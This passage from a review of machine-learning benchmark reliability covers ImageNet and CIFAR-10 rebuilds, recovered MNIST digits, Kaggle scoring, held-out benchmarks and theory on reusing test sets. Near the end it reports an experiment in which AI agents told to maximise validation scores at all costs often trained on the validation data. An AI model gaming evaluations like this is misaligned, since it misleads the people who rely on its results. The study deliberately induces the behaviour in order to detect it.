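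Several details make this result less certain. Each set had 1,000 images, so a real two-point drop in human accuracy could have gone unnoticed. Three of the five people had seen the images during the earlier review, although they waited six months before the test, and the two who had not seen them did just as well. The researchers also don't say which of the three new test sets supplied the 1,000 new images. An equal mixture would have lowered the networks' top-1 accuracy by only about four points on average, so most of the images probably came from MatchedFrequency.

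People did equally well on both test sets, even though Engstrom and colleagues' workers selected the new images less often. Both results can hold because the two groups had different tasks. A Mechanical Turk worker looks over a grid of pictures and may skip one in which the object is small or partly hidden. Participants in the human test studied one picture at a time, could compare it with 100 training examples of any class, and got credit for any valid label. A photograph can be harder to recognize at a glance and still be identifiable by a trained person who takes half a minute. The study didn't test untrained people, so we don't know whether they would also have kept their accuracy.

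### Do better labels remove the drop?

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) relabelled the old images on a larger scale in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, using several models to propose labels for all 50,000 validation images. The researchers kept the original label when every model agreed with it and sent the other 24,889 images to human raters. Five raters for each task said whether each proposed label was present. On the new labels, recent networks had improved substantially less than their original scores suggested. Some of the apparent progress had come from learning how ImageNet's annotators tended to label pictures.

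Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, attributed most of the ImageNetV2 drop to photographs with several valid labels. In the 2025 version of their paper, which covers 315 networks, top-1 accuracy fell by 6 to 14 points. When any valid label counted as correct, the drop was 0 to 11 points, and 78 networks lost less than one point. The researchers also devised a score based on whether a network's top guesses include all the valid labels, averaged over groups of images with the same number of valid labels. By that score, the drop was 0 to 6 points.

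These results depend on labels from two different projects. Anzaku and colleagues used Beyer and colleagues' labels for the old images and labels from *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) for the new ones. Under these labels, about 16% of the old images have several valid answers, compared with about 48% of the new ones. Beyer and colleagues kept a single label for every image on which their models agreed, so half of the old images could not gain a second one. A network that answers "mug" for a picture of a desk with a mug on it might therefore be marked correct in the new set and wrong in the old one, which would shrink the measured drop in accuracy even if the photographs were equally difficult.

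Shankar and colleagues used the same procedure for both sets. In their human test, according to Anzaku and colleagues, 30.0% of the old images and 34.4% of the new ones had several valid labels. This 4.4-point difference is far smaller than the 32-point difference between the separate projects. It could add at most that much to the drop in accuracy, and only if networks got all the extra multi-label images wrong. Anzaku and colleagues conclude that networks do "equally well or even better" on the new images, but their own results contradict this. For images with the same number of labels, networks usually found fewer of the valid labels in the new set.

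The most thorough relabelling so far shows how much these percentages depend on the procedure. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) trained seven annotators to mark the objects in every validation image, and used models to suggest labels the annotators might have missed. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including 3.8% of images that contain none of the 1,000 classes. A third of the images had several valid labels, compared with 11% to 22% in four earlier projects. The annotators were first told to mark everything visible, but the results depended on how far each person zoomed in, so the team changed the rule to objects that a viewer notices immediately. Since careful researchers got figures from 11% to 33% for the same photographs, comparing two sets labelled under different rules gives only weak evidence about the photographs.

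Volkov and colleagues also estimated error rates for ImageNetV2. They took images on which two very different models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, agreed, and counted how often the label differed from the models' answer. The label differed for 11.15% of the ImageNetV2 images and 4.74% of the old ones. But they had corrected the old set's labels and not ImageNetV2's. The result therefore suggests that ImageNetV2 contains several hundred labelling errors, but it isn't evidence that ImageNetV2 has more errors than the old set had before the corrections.

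Another result from the same project suggests that the drop came partly from networks having learned ImageNet's labelling mistakes. EVA-02, a strong network trained on ImageNet, scored 91.3% with the original labels and 91.4% with the corrected ones. A network that recognised objects well but had not learned these mistakes should have gained much more from the corrections. The published figures imply that EVA-02 gave the original, wrong label for at least 1,370 of the 4,150 images whose label the annotators replaced, which added nearly three points to its original accuracy. (The new annotators may be wrong about a few of these images.)

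Networks can learn labeling mistakes from the training images, which came from the same annotation process as the original test set. People who label new photographs years later will repeat some of these mistakes but probably not all, so networks would lose a point or two of accuracy even if the photographs were equally clear. This loss would belong to the distribution gap, since it doesn't require anyone to have tuned a network on the test images. Nobody has measured it directly on ImageNetV2.

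### A second rebuild of CIFAR-10

The bias that Engstrom and colleagues found can't fully explain the drops on rebuilt test sets. Recht and colleagues built a new CIFAR-10 test set, CIFAR-10.1, without matching images on noisy votes, and accuracy still fell. However, those images depended on the judgement of only two people.

Lu, Nott and colleagues published another rebuild, CIFAR-10.2, with their paper *Harder or Different?* (2020). They followed the same procedure but used different annotators. Accuracy fell again, and was about 10% lower than on CIFAR-10 according to *Deephys* (2023), which describes a tool for inspecting what individual units in a network respond to. The units responded to nearly the same features in both sets, and the main difference was that CIFAR-10.2 had many mislabelled or difficult images. Two separate groups of annotators thus produced harder test sets than the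 original, so a quirk of either group is an unlikely cause.

CIFAR-10.2 is also large enough to train on, with 10,000 training images and 2,000 test images, so it can be used to test whether the new images are harder than the old ones or only different. A network trained on the new images should still do better on the old test set if the new images are harder, but better on the new test set if they are only different. Miller and colleagues' tests of networks that had never trained on CIFAR-10, described in the previous section, suggest that the new images are both somewhat harder and somewhat different.

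### What is left of the claim that classifiers are brittle

The explanations for the ImageNet drop overlap, so their contributions can't be added together. For example, hurried workers looking for fences may pass over the photograph of a wedding party in front of a picket fence, which lowers its selection frequency. Under single-label scoring, a network that answers "gown" for the same photograph is marked wrong. Correcting for selection frequency and accepting several labels would both reduce the image's effect. None of these studies made both corrections on the same images, so the drop that would remain after both is unknown. It could well be smaller than the 3.6 points that Engstrom and colleagues were left with.

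Engstrom and colleagues accept that classifiers do worse on less clear images, but they dispute that the new images were as clear as the old ones. The original claim that classifiers are brittle was alarming because accuracy seemed to fall by 12 points between two sets of photographs that people found equally easy. That claim is no longer tenable, because most of the drop disappears when the photographs are properly matched for clarity.

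The 14-point spread between the three test sets shows that an accuracy figure means little without a description of how people chose the images. Recht and colleagues calculated that they could have built an even harder test set from correctly labelled photographs that, on average, more than half of the annotators had selected. The spread is not good evidence of brittleness by itself, because a person would also make more mistakes on blurred or cluttered pictures, and nobody would call that a defect.

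The comparison with people is better evidence for brittleness. Trained labellers kept nearly all their accuracy on the new photographs, while networks lost five to eight points even when any valid label counted as correct. Training on a billion images was not enough to solve the problem for FixRes. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions and found that most techniques for making networks more robust gave no protection against natural changes in the data. The main exception was training on larger and more varied datasets. These comparisons used networks from 2020 or earlier, and some of the newer networks in Anzaku and colleagues' test lost only about six points by the ordinary top-1 measure. The older networks were more sensitive than trained people to small changes in how the photographs were chosen, but the difference was several points rather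 than twelve.

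## Test data held back or recovered from the original collection

Most of the dispute over ImageNetV2 concerns whether its photographs are harder than the original ones. Researchers can avoid that question by testing classifiers on spare examples from the original collection. If the dataset's creators set those examples aside at random, there is no distribution gap, and any drop in accuracy beyond chance comes from adaptivity.

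Few datasets have spare examples like these. Two studies from 2019 found close substitutes. One used a set of handwritten digits that had been missing for 25 years, and the other used the records of online competitions.

### The lost MNIST digits

MNIST is a collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. Researchers have tested classifiers on the same 10,000 digits since the 1990s, so they have had plenty of time to overfit to them. MNIST's creators, Yann LeCun, Corinna Cortes and Christopher Burges, first made a test set of 60,000 digits. They then cut it to 10,000, possibly because computers in 1994 were too slow for the full set, and the other 50,000 were lost. Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed them in *Cold Case*.

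They could do so because the source data still existed. Every MNIST digit comes from a larger collection by NIST, the US standards institute. Census Bureau employees wrote some of its digits, and 500 high school students wrote the rest, which are much harder to classify. MNIST's creators put digits from 250 of the students in the training set and digits from the other 250 in the test set, then filled the rest of each set with employees' digits.

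A 1994 paper explains which digits went into the training and test sets, but gives few details of how MNIST's creators turned large black-and-white scans into small grey images. Yadav and Bottou started from an unusual routine they knew for shrinking images in Lush, an old programming system. Classifiers behaved much the same on the researchers' first reconstruction as on MNIST. But many handwritten digits look alike, so the researchers couldn't tell which reconstructed image matched which original.

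They made progress by finding a few unmistakable digits, such as the faintest zero in the training set, and adjusting their code until the grey pixels along the edges matched the originals. Soon the images were close enough for an algorithm to pair each reconstruction with an original, and the worst matches showed what was still wrong. For example, the published recipe had produced one extra zero, a duplicate that MNIST's creators had noticed and removed.

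In the final version, called QMNIST, 59,853 of the 60,000 training images line up exactly with the originals and the other 147 are one pixel off. After alignment, no pixel differs by more than 3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Yadav and Bottou used only the training images to make their adjustments, so the 10,000 published test digits provided a separate check. LeNet-5, an early neural network for reading digits, misread 0.82% of the published test digits and 0.81% of their reconstructions, so reconstruction errors are unlikely to explain a different score on the recovered digits.

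| Classifier | Errors on the published 10,000 | Errors on the same 10,000, reconstructed | Errors on the recovered 50,000 | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three modern networks combined (best) | 0.24% | 0.24% | 0.32% | 0.08 |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.37% | 0.53% | 0.16 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.42% | 0.51% | 0.10 |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82% | 0.81% | 1.08% | 0.26 |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.47% | 1.80% | 0.33 |
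| Simple network with 800 hidden units | 1.61% | 1.61% | 2.02% | 0.41 |
| Nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 2.94% | 3.19% | 0.24 |

Every classifier made more errors on the recovered digits, but the largest rise in error rate was 0.41 percentage points. MNIST is so easy that no good classifier could lose many points, so relative increases are a fairer comparison. Error rates rose by 8% to 43% on the recovered digits, whereas they roughly doubled or tripled on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set.

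Adaptivity may not explain even these small rises. For most of the classifiers, the confidence intervals for the published and recovered digits overlap. The differences all go in the same direction, but every classifier was tested on the same digits, and the published 10,000 may simply have been slightly easier for all of them.

The published digits were also not a purely random sample. The students' half looks random, but the other half is a consecutive run of images written by only 48 census employees. Digits by the same person resemble each other, so results on this half depend more on chance than its size suggests. Yadav and Bottou expect this to do little harm, because the employees wrote clearly and their digits cause few errors.

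Nearest neighbours provides a rough check because it has hardly any settings for researchers to tune. Its error rate still rose by 0.24 points, about as much as LeNet-5's, which suggests that the published digits are a little easier. But its errors rose proportionally by only 8%, compared with about a third for LeNet-5, so some adaptation to those digits is also possible. Either way, 25 years of testing on the same digits seems to have inflated scores by at most a few tenths of a point.

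The ranking of the classifiers hardly changed. In the table, only VGG-11 and ResNet-18 trade places, and they were four errors apart on the published 10,000 digits. The best settings for nearest neighbours and for the support vector machine were also the same on both sets of digits. For simple networks, the best size changed from 700 hidden units to 1,100, but all sizes from 300 to 1,100 did about equally well.

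### Why rankings last longer than scores

Yadav and Bottou attribute the stable ranking to the fact that all the classifiers took the same test. Only the digits that one classifier gets right and the other gets wrong help to show which is better. Let a be the number that only the first classifier gets wrong, and b the number that only the second gets wrong. If the two were equally good, each of these digits would be like a coin toss, and a − b would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about √(a + b). A researcher can therefore be 95% confident that the first classifier is worse if

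a − b ≥ 1.7 × √(a + b)

In Yadav and Bottou's example, the first classifier makes 200 errors on 10,000 digits and the second makes 170. Only the first misclassifies 40 of the digits (a), and only the second misclassifies 10 (b). The difference of 30 exceeds the threshold of 1.7 × √50, or about 12, so the first classifier is clearly worse. Comparing their separate error rates, 2.0% and 1.7%, wouldn't show this, because each has a margin of error of about 0.3 points and the two intervals overlap.

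The advantage grows when researchers use the test set many times. The more comparisons they make, the more likely at least one is to be misleading by chance. The Bonferroni correction, a standard remedy, divides the permitted 5% risk of error by the number of comparisons. The finding that the first classifier is worse would still be statistically significant after correcting for 4,545 comparisons. But correcting for just 50 experiments widens the interval for the first classifier's own error rate to 1.5% to 2.5%, which includes the second classifier's 1.7%.

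The correction assumes that researchers list all their comparisons before they start. In practice, they use each result to decide what to try next, which can overfit a test set much faster. Theorists have several explanations for why such overfitting seldom happens.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, routinely holds back test data. Entrants download all the test examples without their labels and submit a prediction for each one. Kaggle randomly divides the examples into a public part and a private part, and doesn't reveal which examples are in each. During the competition, entrants see only their score on the public part. When the competition ends, Kaggle releases the private scores, which decide the winner.

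An entrant can therefore tune a model to the public examples but gets no feedback on the private ones. If the division is random, a submission's public score minus its private score estimates its adaptivity gap, with some random error. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) compared the two scores in 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. They looked most closely at the 34 that used accuracy as the score.

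They first plotted private against public accuracy for every submission. In 33 of the 34 competitions, the points lay close to the line where the two scores are equal. If entrants had mostly been overfitting, private scores would have levelled off while public scores kept rising. They then looked at only the top 10% of submissions by public score, where overfitting should be worst. The table gives the results for the four accuracy competitions with the most submissions.

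| Competition | Submissions | Public examples | Private examples | Gap among the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting voting outcomes | 35,247 | 249,344 | 249,343 | Almost none |
| Allstate insurance purchases | 24,532 | 59,657 | 139,199 | About 1 point, public higher |
| TensorFlow speech recognition | 24,263 | 3,171 | 155,365 | About 1 point, private higher |
| Cdiscount product images | 5,859 | 530,455 | 1,237,727 | Almost none |

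Overfitting can't explain the gap in the speech competition, because it would produce a gap in the opposite direction. With only 3,171 public examples, a difference of one percentage point could easily be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the Allstate gap, because with accuracy around 55% and so many examples, it would typically produce a gap of only about a quarter of a point. Some overfitting probably occurred there, but it amounted to about one point after more than 24,000 submissions.

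Roelofs and colleagues also calculated how often a random division of the test examples would produce a gap as large as each one they saw. Large gaps were more common than chance would predict in most of the four competitions. They were most common among the top submissions and least common among each team's first attempt, as overfitting would cause. But the calculation treats every submission as if it had its own random division, when all the entries in a competition share one. Many entrants also use the same software, so a single lucky division can inflate the scores of thousands of similar models.

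In 29 of the 34 accuracy competitions, the difference between public and private scores, averaged over all submissions, was within two points in either direction, and public scores did not tend to be higher. The other five had larger gaps, and each had an unusual test set. In a competition to detect the surface under a robot, the organisers confirmed that the public and private parts of the test set were not comparable random samples. Another competition used about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. Of the remaining three, one had only 90 public examples, another had only 209 private examples, and the third had only 100 private examples.

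Roelofs and colleagues don't count any of the five as overfitting. That is clearly right for the robot competition, where the uneven division created a distribution gap. It is less clear for the tiny test sets because, as they note, entrants can more easily work out which examples are public when there are few of them. But the gaps shrank among the best submissions, where overfitting should have widened them. The finding of little overfitting is most reliable for large test sets, and the researchers tentatively suggest a minimum of 10,000 examples.

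Later data from Kaggle show much the same pattern. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) reports that public and private scores generally move together over a competition, though a few competitions have large gaps between the two.

### Would the result hold outside competitions?

Kaggle entrants have less opportunity to overfit than researchers who use a standard dataset for decades, because competitions usually last months. ARC Prize 2025, a Kaggle contest in solving visual puzzles, ran from March to November and drew 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams, or about ten per team (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*). Kaggle also limits how often teams can submit and, to some extent, the precision of the public scores it reports (Blum and Hardt, 2015, *The Ladder*). Roelofs and colleagues suggest that their results cast doubt on the value of limiting test-set reuse. But Kaggle already had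 limits, so its data can't show what would happen without them.

Entrants also know that a hidden test set will decide the prize, which gives them a good reason not to chase the public score, though some still do. In a competition to detect the Higgs boson in particle-physics data, one team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team led the public ranking but finished eighth, and its public score had a sharp peak that was missing from its private score. A researcher who tunes a network on the CIFAR-10 test set in the same way faces no final ranking on hidden data and can publish the peak score.

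When hundreds of entries have nearly the same score, chance differences of a fraction of a point can move a team many places, so a fall in rank is not always a sign of overfitting. Roelofs and colleagues therefore compared scores instead of ranks.

### Language-model benchmarks with a private part

Some newer benchmarks for language models also keep part of their data private, mainly because models may have seen published questions during training. One example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI paid for it and has the solutions to most of the problems, and Epoch AI holds back the rest. In the table, the figures for GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken, come from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Those for its predecessor come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

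| Model | Problems | Solved where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved where it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 (hardest) | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 (hardest) | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |

The ten-point gap on Tiers 1–3 has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, so it is weak evidence that access to the solutions helped. On Tier 4 the gap is reversed, with both models doing better on the 20 held-back problems, which may simply be easier. Epoch AI found neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's gaps statistically significant. The scores also predate June 2026, when Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

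A benchmark's creators can check whether its public and private parts are equally hard by testing models before publishing any problems. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) did this for *GIM*, a benchmark of 820 reasoning problems, 615 of which they have since released. While all the problems were still private, they tested 22 models at various settings and estimated each one's ability separately on the two parts. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of about 0.97, and the median difference between them was 0.13 on a scale where the best and worst models were about 3 apart. If a future model does much better on the public problems, the researchers can compare its gap with these earlier differences.

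The puzzles in ARC Prize 2025 came from ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark with public, semi-private and private sets of 120 puzzles each. According to ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-2*, its creators tried to make the sets equally hard using tests on more than 400 people, and expect scores to differ by less than one point without overfitting. Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, reports that his system solved 76.1% of the public set and 72.9% of the semi-private set. He suggests several reasons for the gap, including technical trouble during the semi-private test. But if the sets were simple random samples, chance alone would produce a gap of more than three points over half the time.

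Other versions of the benchmark don't have matched sets. According to ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC Prize Verified*, the public puzzles are easier than the semi-private ones in ARC-AGI-1 and harder in ARC-AGI-3. A gap between public and semi-private scores on either version therefore partly reflects this difference in difficulty.

Closely matched public and private test sets can also hide overfitting. Chollet and colleagues argue that if the puzzles in the two sets are similar enough, a model can overfit to that type of puzzle without having seen the private ones. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of numbers without mentioning the ARC benchmark or its colours. The model's reasoning still used the correct ARC colours for the numbers, such as green for 3, so it had probably trained on a lot of ARC data. Such familiarity would raise its public and private scores alike, so the gap between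 them would not reveal it.

Images held back from an old dataset would have the same limitation. The network EVA-02 had learned many of ImageNet's labelling mistakes. It would probably benefit from similar mistakes in the labels of held-back ImageNet photographs, because those labels would have come from the same annotation process.

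## Theory and experiments on reusing a test set

Researchers found little or no adaptivity gap in most Kaggle competitions, or on MNIST after 25 years of use, although in theory the gap could have been far larger.

### Models chosen in advance

Suppose a researcher fixes k models before seeing any test results, then tests them all on the same n examples. Each score will differ by chance from the model's population accuracy. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how often the difference for one model exceeds a margin ε:

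Pr( |A(S) − A(D)| > ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

The probability that at least one of the k scores is off by more than ε is at most the sum of k such terms, or 2k exp(−2nε²). This step is the union bound. Setting the sum equal to a small permitted risk δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / 2n )

With 10,000 test examples and a 5% risk, the margin is 1.4 percentage points for one model, 2.3 points for 1,000 models and 3.0 points for a million. Testing more models adds little to the margin because the number of models, k, appears only inside a logarithm. But the formula holds only if nobody uses one model's score to design or choose another.

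### How adaptive choice breaks the guarantee

When researchers use earlier scores to decide what to try next, the worst-case error grows in proportion to √(k/n) instead of √(log k / n), as Cynthia Dwork and colleagues showed in 2015. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt describe a simple attack that produces an error of this size. It works on a test with two equally common classes, even if the attacker knows nothing about the examples:

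1. Submit k random lists of labels and note their scores.
2. Discard every list that scored below 50%.
3. For each test example, give the label that most of the remaining lists gave.

A random list scores 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. The lists that survive step 2 average about 0.4/√n above 50%, so on any one example, each is slightly more likely to be right than wrong. The majority vote adds up these small advantages. With about k/2 lists voting, its accuracy on the test set is roughly

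50% + 23% × √(k/n)

as long as k is much smaller than n. With 10,000 examples and 1,000 lists, the vote scores about 57%. On new examples it would still score 50%, because the attacker has learned nothing about how to classify them. The 2.3-point margin for 1,000 models doesn't cover the vote, because the attacker constructed it after seeing the scores.

Dwork and colleagues proposed adding random noise to the published scores. Later mathematical work showed that this reduces the worst-case error to about k^(1/4)/√n, where k is the number of scores published and n is the number of test examples. Ignoring constants, the worst-case error after 10,000 noisy scores is the same as after 100 exact ones.

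### The Ladder

No efficient method can keep every score accurate for more than about n² adaptively chosen models, under a standard assumption in computer science. Blum and Hardt avoided this limit by asking for less. Their algorithm, the Ladder, tries to keep only the best score so far accurate:

1. Store the best score published so far.
2. When a new model arrives, compute its test score without publishing it.
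3. If this score beats the stored one by more than a fixed step, round it to the nearest multiple of the step, publish it and store it.
4. Otherwise, publish the stored score again.

For example, suppose the best score is 80% and the step is one point. An entrant whose model scores 80.6% sees 80% again and can't tell whether the model was slightly better or much worse. An entrant whose model scores 81.3% sees 81%.

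With a one-point step, the published score can rise at most about 100 times, however many models people submit. An entrant learns only when those rises happened and how large they were. This limits how many different models the entrant could end up with, so Blum and Hardt could apply the union bound to all of them. The resulting error is of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), so it depends on the number of submissions only through its logarithm.

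Choosing the step in advance is difficult, so Blum and Hardt also devised a version that sets it automatically. It publishes a new score only if the improvement is large compared with the chance variation in the difference between the two models. They tested it against a form of the attack that keeps only the random lists setting a new record. About seven in a thousand random lists would set a record, too few to bias the vote much. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own system.

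### Why practice looks better than the worst case

Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers may already behave as if the Ladder were in place. If they build only on clear improvements and ignore small changes in the score, they learn little about the particular test examples.

Real models also make similar mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet classifiers. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. A test set that happens to contain few difficult images therefore raises all their scores together, and testing another similar model adds little chance of an unusually lucky score.

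Under the ordinary union bound, researchers could test about 257,000 models on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and have a 95% chance that every score was within one percentage point of population accuracy. Taking the similarity between models into account allows about four times as many. The number rises to 100 million if every image is either easy for all models or one where their errors are independent. Arora and Zhang (2021) object in *Rip van Winkle's Razor* that this assumption is hard to verify. All these figures apply to models chosen in advance, but Mania and colleagues also found high similarity among networks from an automated search in which earlier results guided later choices.

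The attack is also harder when there are many classes. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) proved that the number of scores an attacker needs grows at least in proportion to the number of classes. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) then determined how much overfitting is possible in total.

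Real attackers usually start with a good model, which removes much of this protection. If they know that the right label is probably one of the model's top two predictions, they have only two options per image instead of 1,000. Even so, the best attack Feldman and colleagues found on ImageNet gained only about three points from 5,000 scores. A researcher is unlikely to carry out such an attack by accident.

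Arora and Zhang's own explanation is that published models have short descriptions. They imagine a referee who knows everything about the field up to the creation of the test set, and nothing after it. This referee already understands "Train with momentum 0.9" but needs a full explanation of batch normalization, which became popular later, perhaps only because it did well on this test set. If b bits are enough for the referee to reproduce a model, there are at most 2^b such models. The union bound then gives an error of order √(b/n), even if researchers tested millions of models along the way.

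Arora and Zhang needed between 426 and 1,032 bits to describe ResNet-152, a well-known ImageNet network, depending on how they counted. Its top-5 error on the validation images was 4.5%, and the bound limits its population error to 7.4% for the shortest description or 9.5% for the longest. This rules out severe overfitting but allows an adaptivity gap of up to three to five percentage points.

### Tuning every model on the test set

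These explanations suggest that ordinary tuning on a test set should do little damage. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the damage by training 36,000 models. Such tuning is common. The official ImageNet example for PyTorch, a widely used software library, keeps whichever version of a network scores best on the validation images, which usually also serve as the test set.

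The experiment covered five benchmarks, with eight network designs on each. For every design, the researchers divided the data at random 30 times, and each time trained 30 versions with random settings. They picked one version by its score on a validation set and another by its score on the test set. They measured inflation as the difference between the two versions' test scores.

| Benchmark | Examples available | Average inflation (points) | Designs that overtake a rival by tuning on the test set alone | Designs that overtake a rival when all tune on the test set |
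|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one text follow from another?) | 2,767 | 1.8 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| MNIST-1D (digits as signals) | 4,000 | 1.1 | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 4,076 | 1.3 | 5 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 9,594 | 0.6 | 4 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 | 0.1 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Tuning on the test set inflated every design's score, generally by more on the smaller benchmarks. When every design was tuned this way, the ranking changed by only two swaps, both between designs whose scores differed by much less than the normal variation from run to run. But when one design was tuned on the test set and its rivals were not, 18 of the 40 designs moved ahead of a rival. A researcher who doesn't tune on the test set can therefore lose to a competitor who does, even if the competitor's method is worse.

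Fregonara and colleagues also tested the chosen CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-10.1, Recht and colleagues' rebuilt test set. Networks picked by test score did no better on it than those picked by validation score, so the small advantage was specific to the original test images.

An inflation of 0.1 points is tiny compared with the drops of 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10.1, but the experiment reused the test set much less intensively than years of research would. Each design had only 30 attempts per run, and the settings were random, so no result influenced the next attempt. The CIFAR-10 result is also weak evidence about rankings, because most of those designs were too far apart in accuracy for tuning to change their order.

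### Old designs on datasets they had never reported

Burzer, King and colleagues (2026), in *HARENA*, looked for signs that a decade of real research had led to overfitting on commonly used datasets. They studied human activity recognition, in which a model uses data from motion sensors in a phone or watch to identify what the wearer is doing, such as walking or climbing stairs. Of the 16 neural-network designs they compared, 13 had published results on the Opportunity dataset and 11 on PAMAP2. If designers had overfitted to these datasets, their networks should do relatively worse on others.

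The researchers retrained all 16 designs in the same way on 29 datasets, 14 of which did not appear in any of the original publications. They compared each design with the median model on the same dataset, because the previously reported datasets were easier. Eight designs did better on the datasets reported in their own publications, and eight did worse. With shorter sensor recordings, six did better and ten did worse. About 90% of pairs of models ranked in the same order on the reported and never-reported datasets, which is typical for any random division of the 29 datasets.

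These results show no sign of overfitting. However, designers may have tried some of the other datasets without reporting it, and Burzer and colleagues could not check whether they had. Like the ImageNot study, theirs used retrained networks, so it tests the designs rather than the published accuracies.

A ranking can be misleading even without overfitting. In one comparison of networks, the rankings on two single datasets typically agreed on only about 60% of pairs of networks, so a designer who reports results on just one or two datasets may show an advantage that doesn't exist on others. CNN-HAR, which dates from 2015 and was the oldest network in the comparison, had the best average score.

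### AI agents that search for models

AI agents can now run hundreds of experiments against the same validation set, so they could overfit much faster than people. They also make it possible to test Arora and Zhang's explanation directly, because a new agent has no information about an earlier agent's work except what it is given. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) used agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus to search for good models on eight datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Another agent summarised each successful strategy in at most 32 tokens (pieces of text about as long as a short word). A new agent then tried to reproduce the result using only this summary and the training data.

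The new agents came within 5% of the original result, or beat it, at 38 of 41 points where the first agent had improved its score. One language-model strategy still worked when compressed to 16 tokens, which covered choices such as the network's size and the training method, but performance fell sharply at eight tokens.

In another experiment, the searching agent learned only whether each model had beaten the previous best. This is stricter than the Ladder, which publishes a rounded score. The agents did as well as those that saw full scores, or slightly better. If an agent tests 50 models and improves seven times, there are only about 14 million possible sequences of answers it could have seen by its last improvement. Treating these as 14 million models chosen in advance gives a margin of 4.7 points for 5,000 validation examples, and a sharper calculation for classifiers reduces this to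 2.5 points or less. The actual differences between validation scores and scores on separate held-out data were at most 1.9 points.

Bertran and colleagues then tried to make the agents overfit by giving them direct access to the validation examples and telling them to maximise the validation score at all costs. For several tasks, they also used smaller validation sets or added wrong labels. Many agents simply trained on the validation data. At 38 of 102 points, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on held-out data. New agents given a 128-token summary failed to reproduce any of these 38 inflated results, and also failed at 6 of the other 64 points. Failing to reproduce a result from a short description is therefore a good warning sign of overfitting, at least when the overfitting is this blatant.

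Unlike the sleeping referee, a language model was trained on papers about what works on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and it may also have memorised some of the examples. A short prompt can draw on this information without containing it, so the experiments can't rule out overfitting already present in the model.

### When a leaderboard reports many scores

The Ladder's protection depends on there being one overall score. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies benchmarks that score models on several tasks and let users choose how to weight them. A model with a mediocre average can still be the best for someone who cares mostly about coding. Many more submissions can therefore become the best under some weighting, and each one that does reveals something about the test set.

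They proved that, for a fixed number of tasks, the test set needs to grow only in proportion to log k to keep the best scores accurate in the worst case, where k is the number of submissions. Once the number of tasks reaches a multiple of log k, the test set must grow in proportion to √k. Going from 10,000 submissions to a million multiplies log k by 1.5 but √k by 10.

They also attacked four language-model benchmarks with a version of Blum and Hardt's majority vote. Each submission sent each question to one of two existing models, chosen at random. In one setting, the attacker saw a submission's score on every task unless an earlier submission had beaten it on all of them. In the other, the attacker saw the overall score only when it set a new record. The attacker then combined the promising submissions, and the researchers tested the combination on held-out questions. A false winner ranked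 first against the real models on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones.

| Benchmark | Score gap, task scores (points) | Score gap, overall records only (points) | False winners, task scores | False winners, overall records only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 6.4 | 3.9 | 93% | 56% |
| LiveBench | 10.5 | 7.2 | 88% | 76% |
| HELM Lite | 4.6 | 2.0 | 99% | 1% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 11.9 | 3.5 | 100% | 61% |

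In nine out of ten attacks, the largest difference between reused and held-out results was below the score gap shown. The attacks used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on the other benchmarks. None of the combinations came first on the held-out questions.

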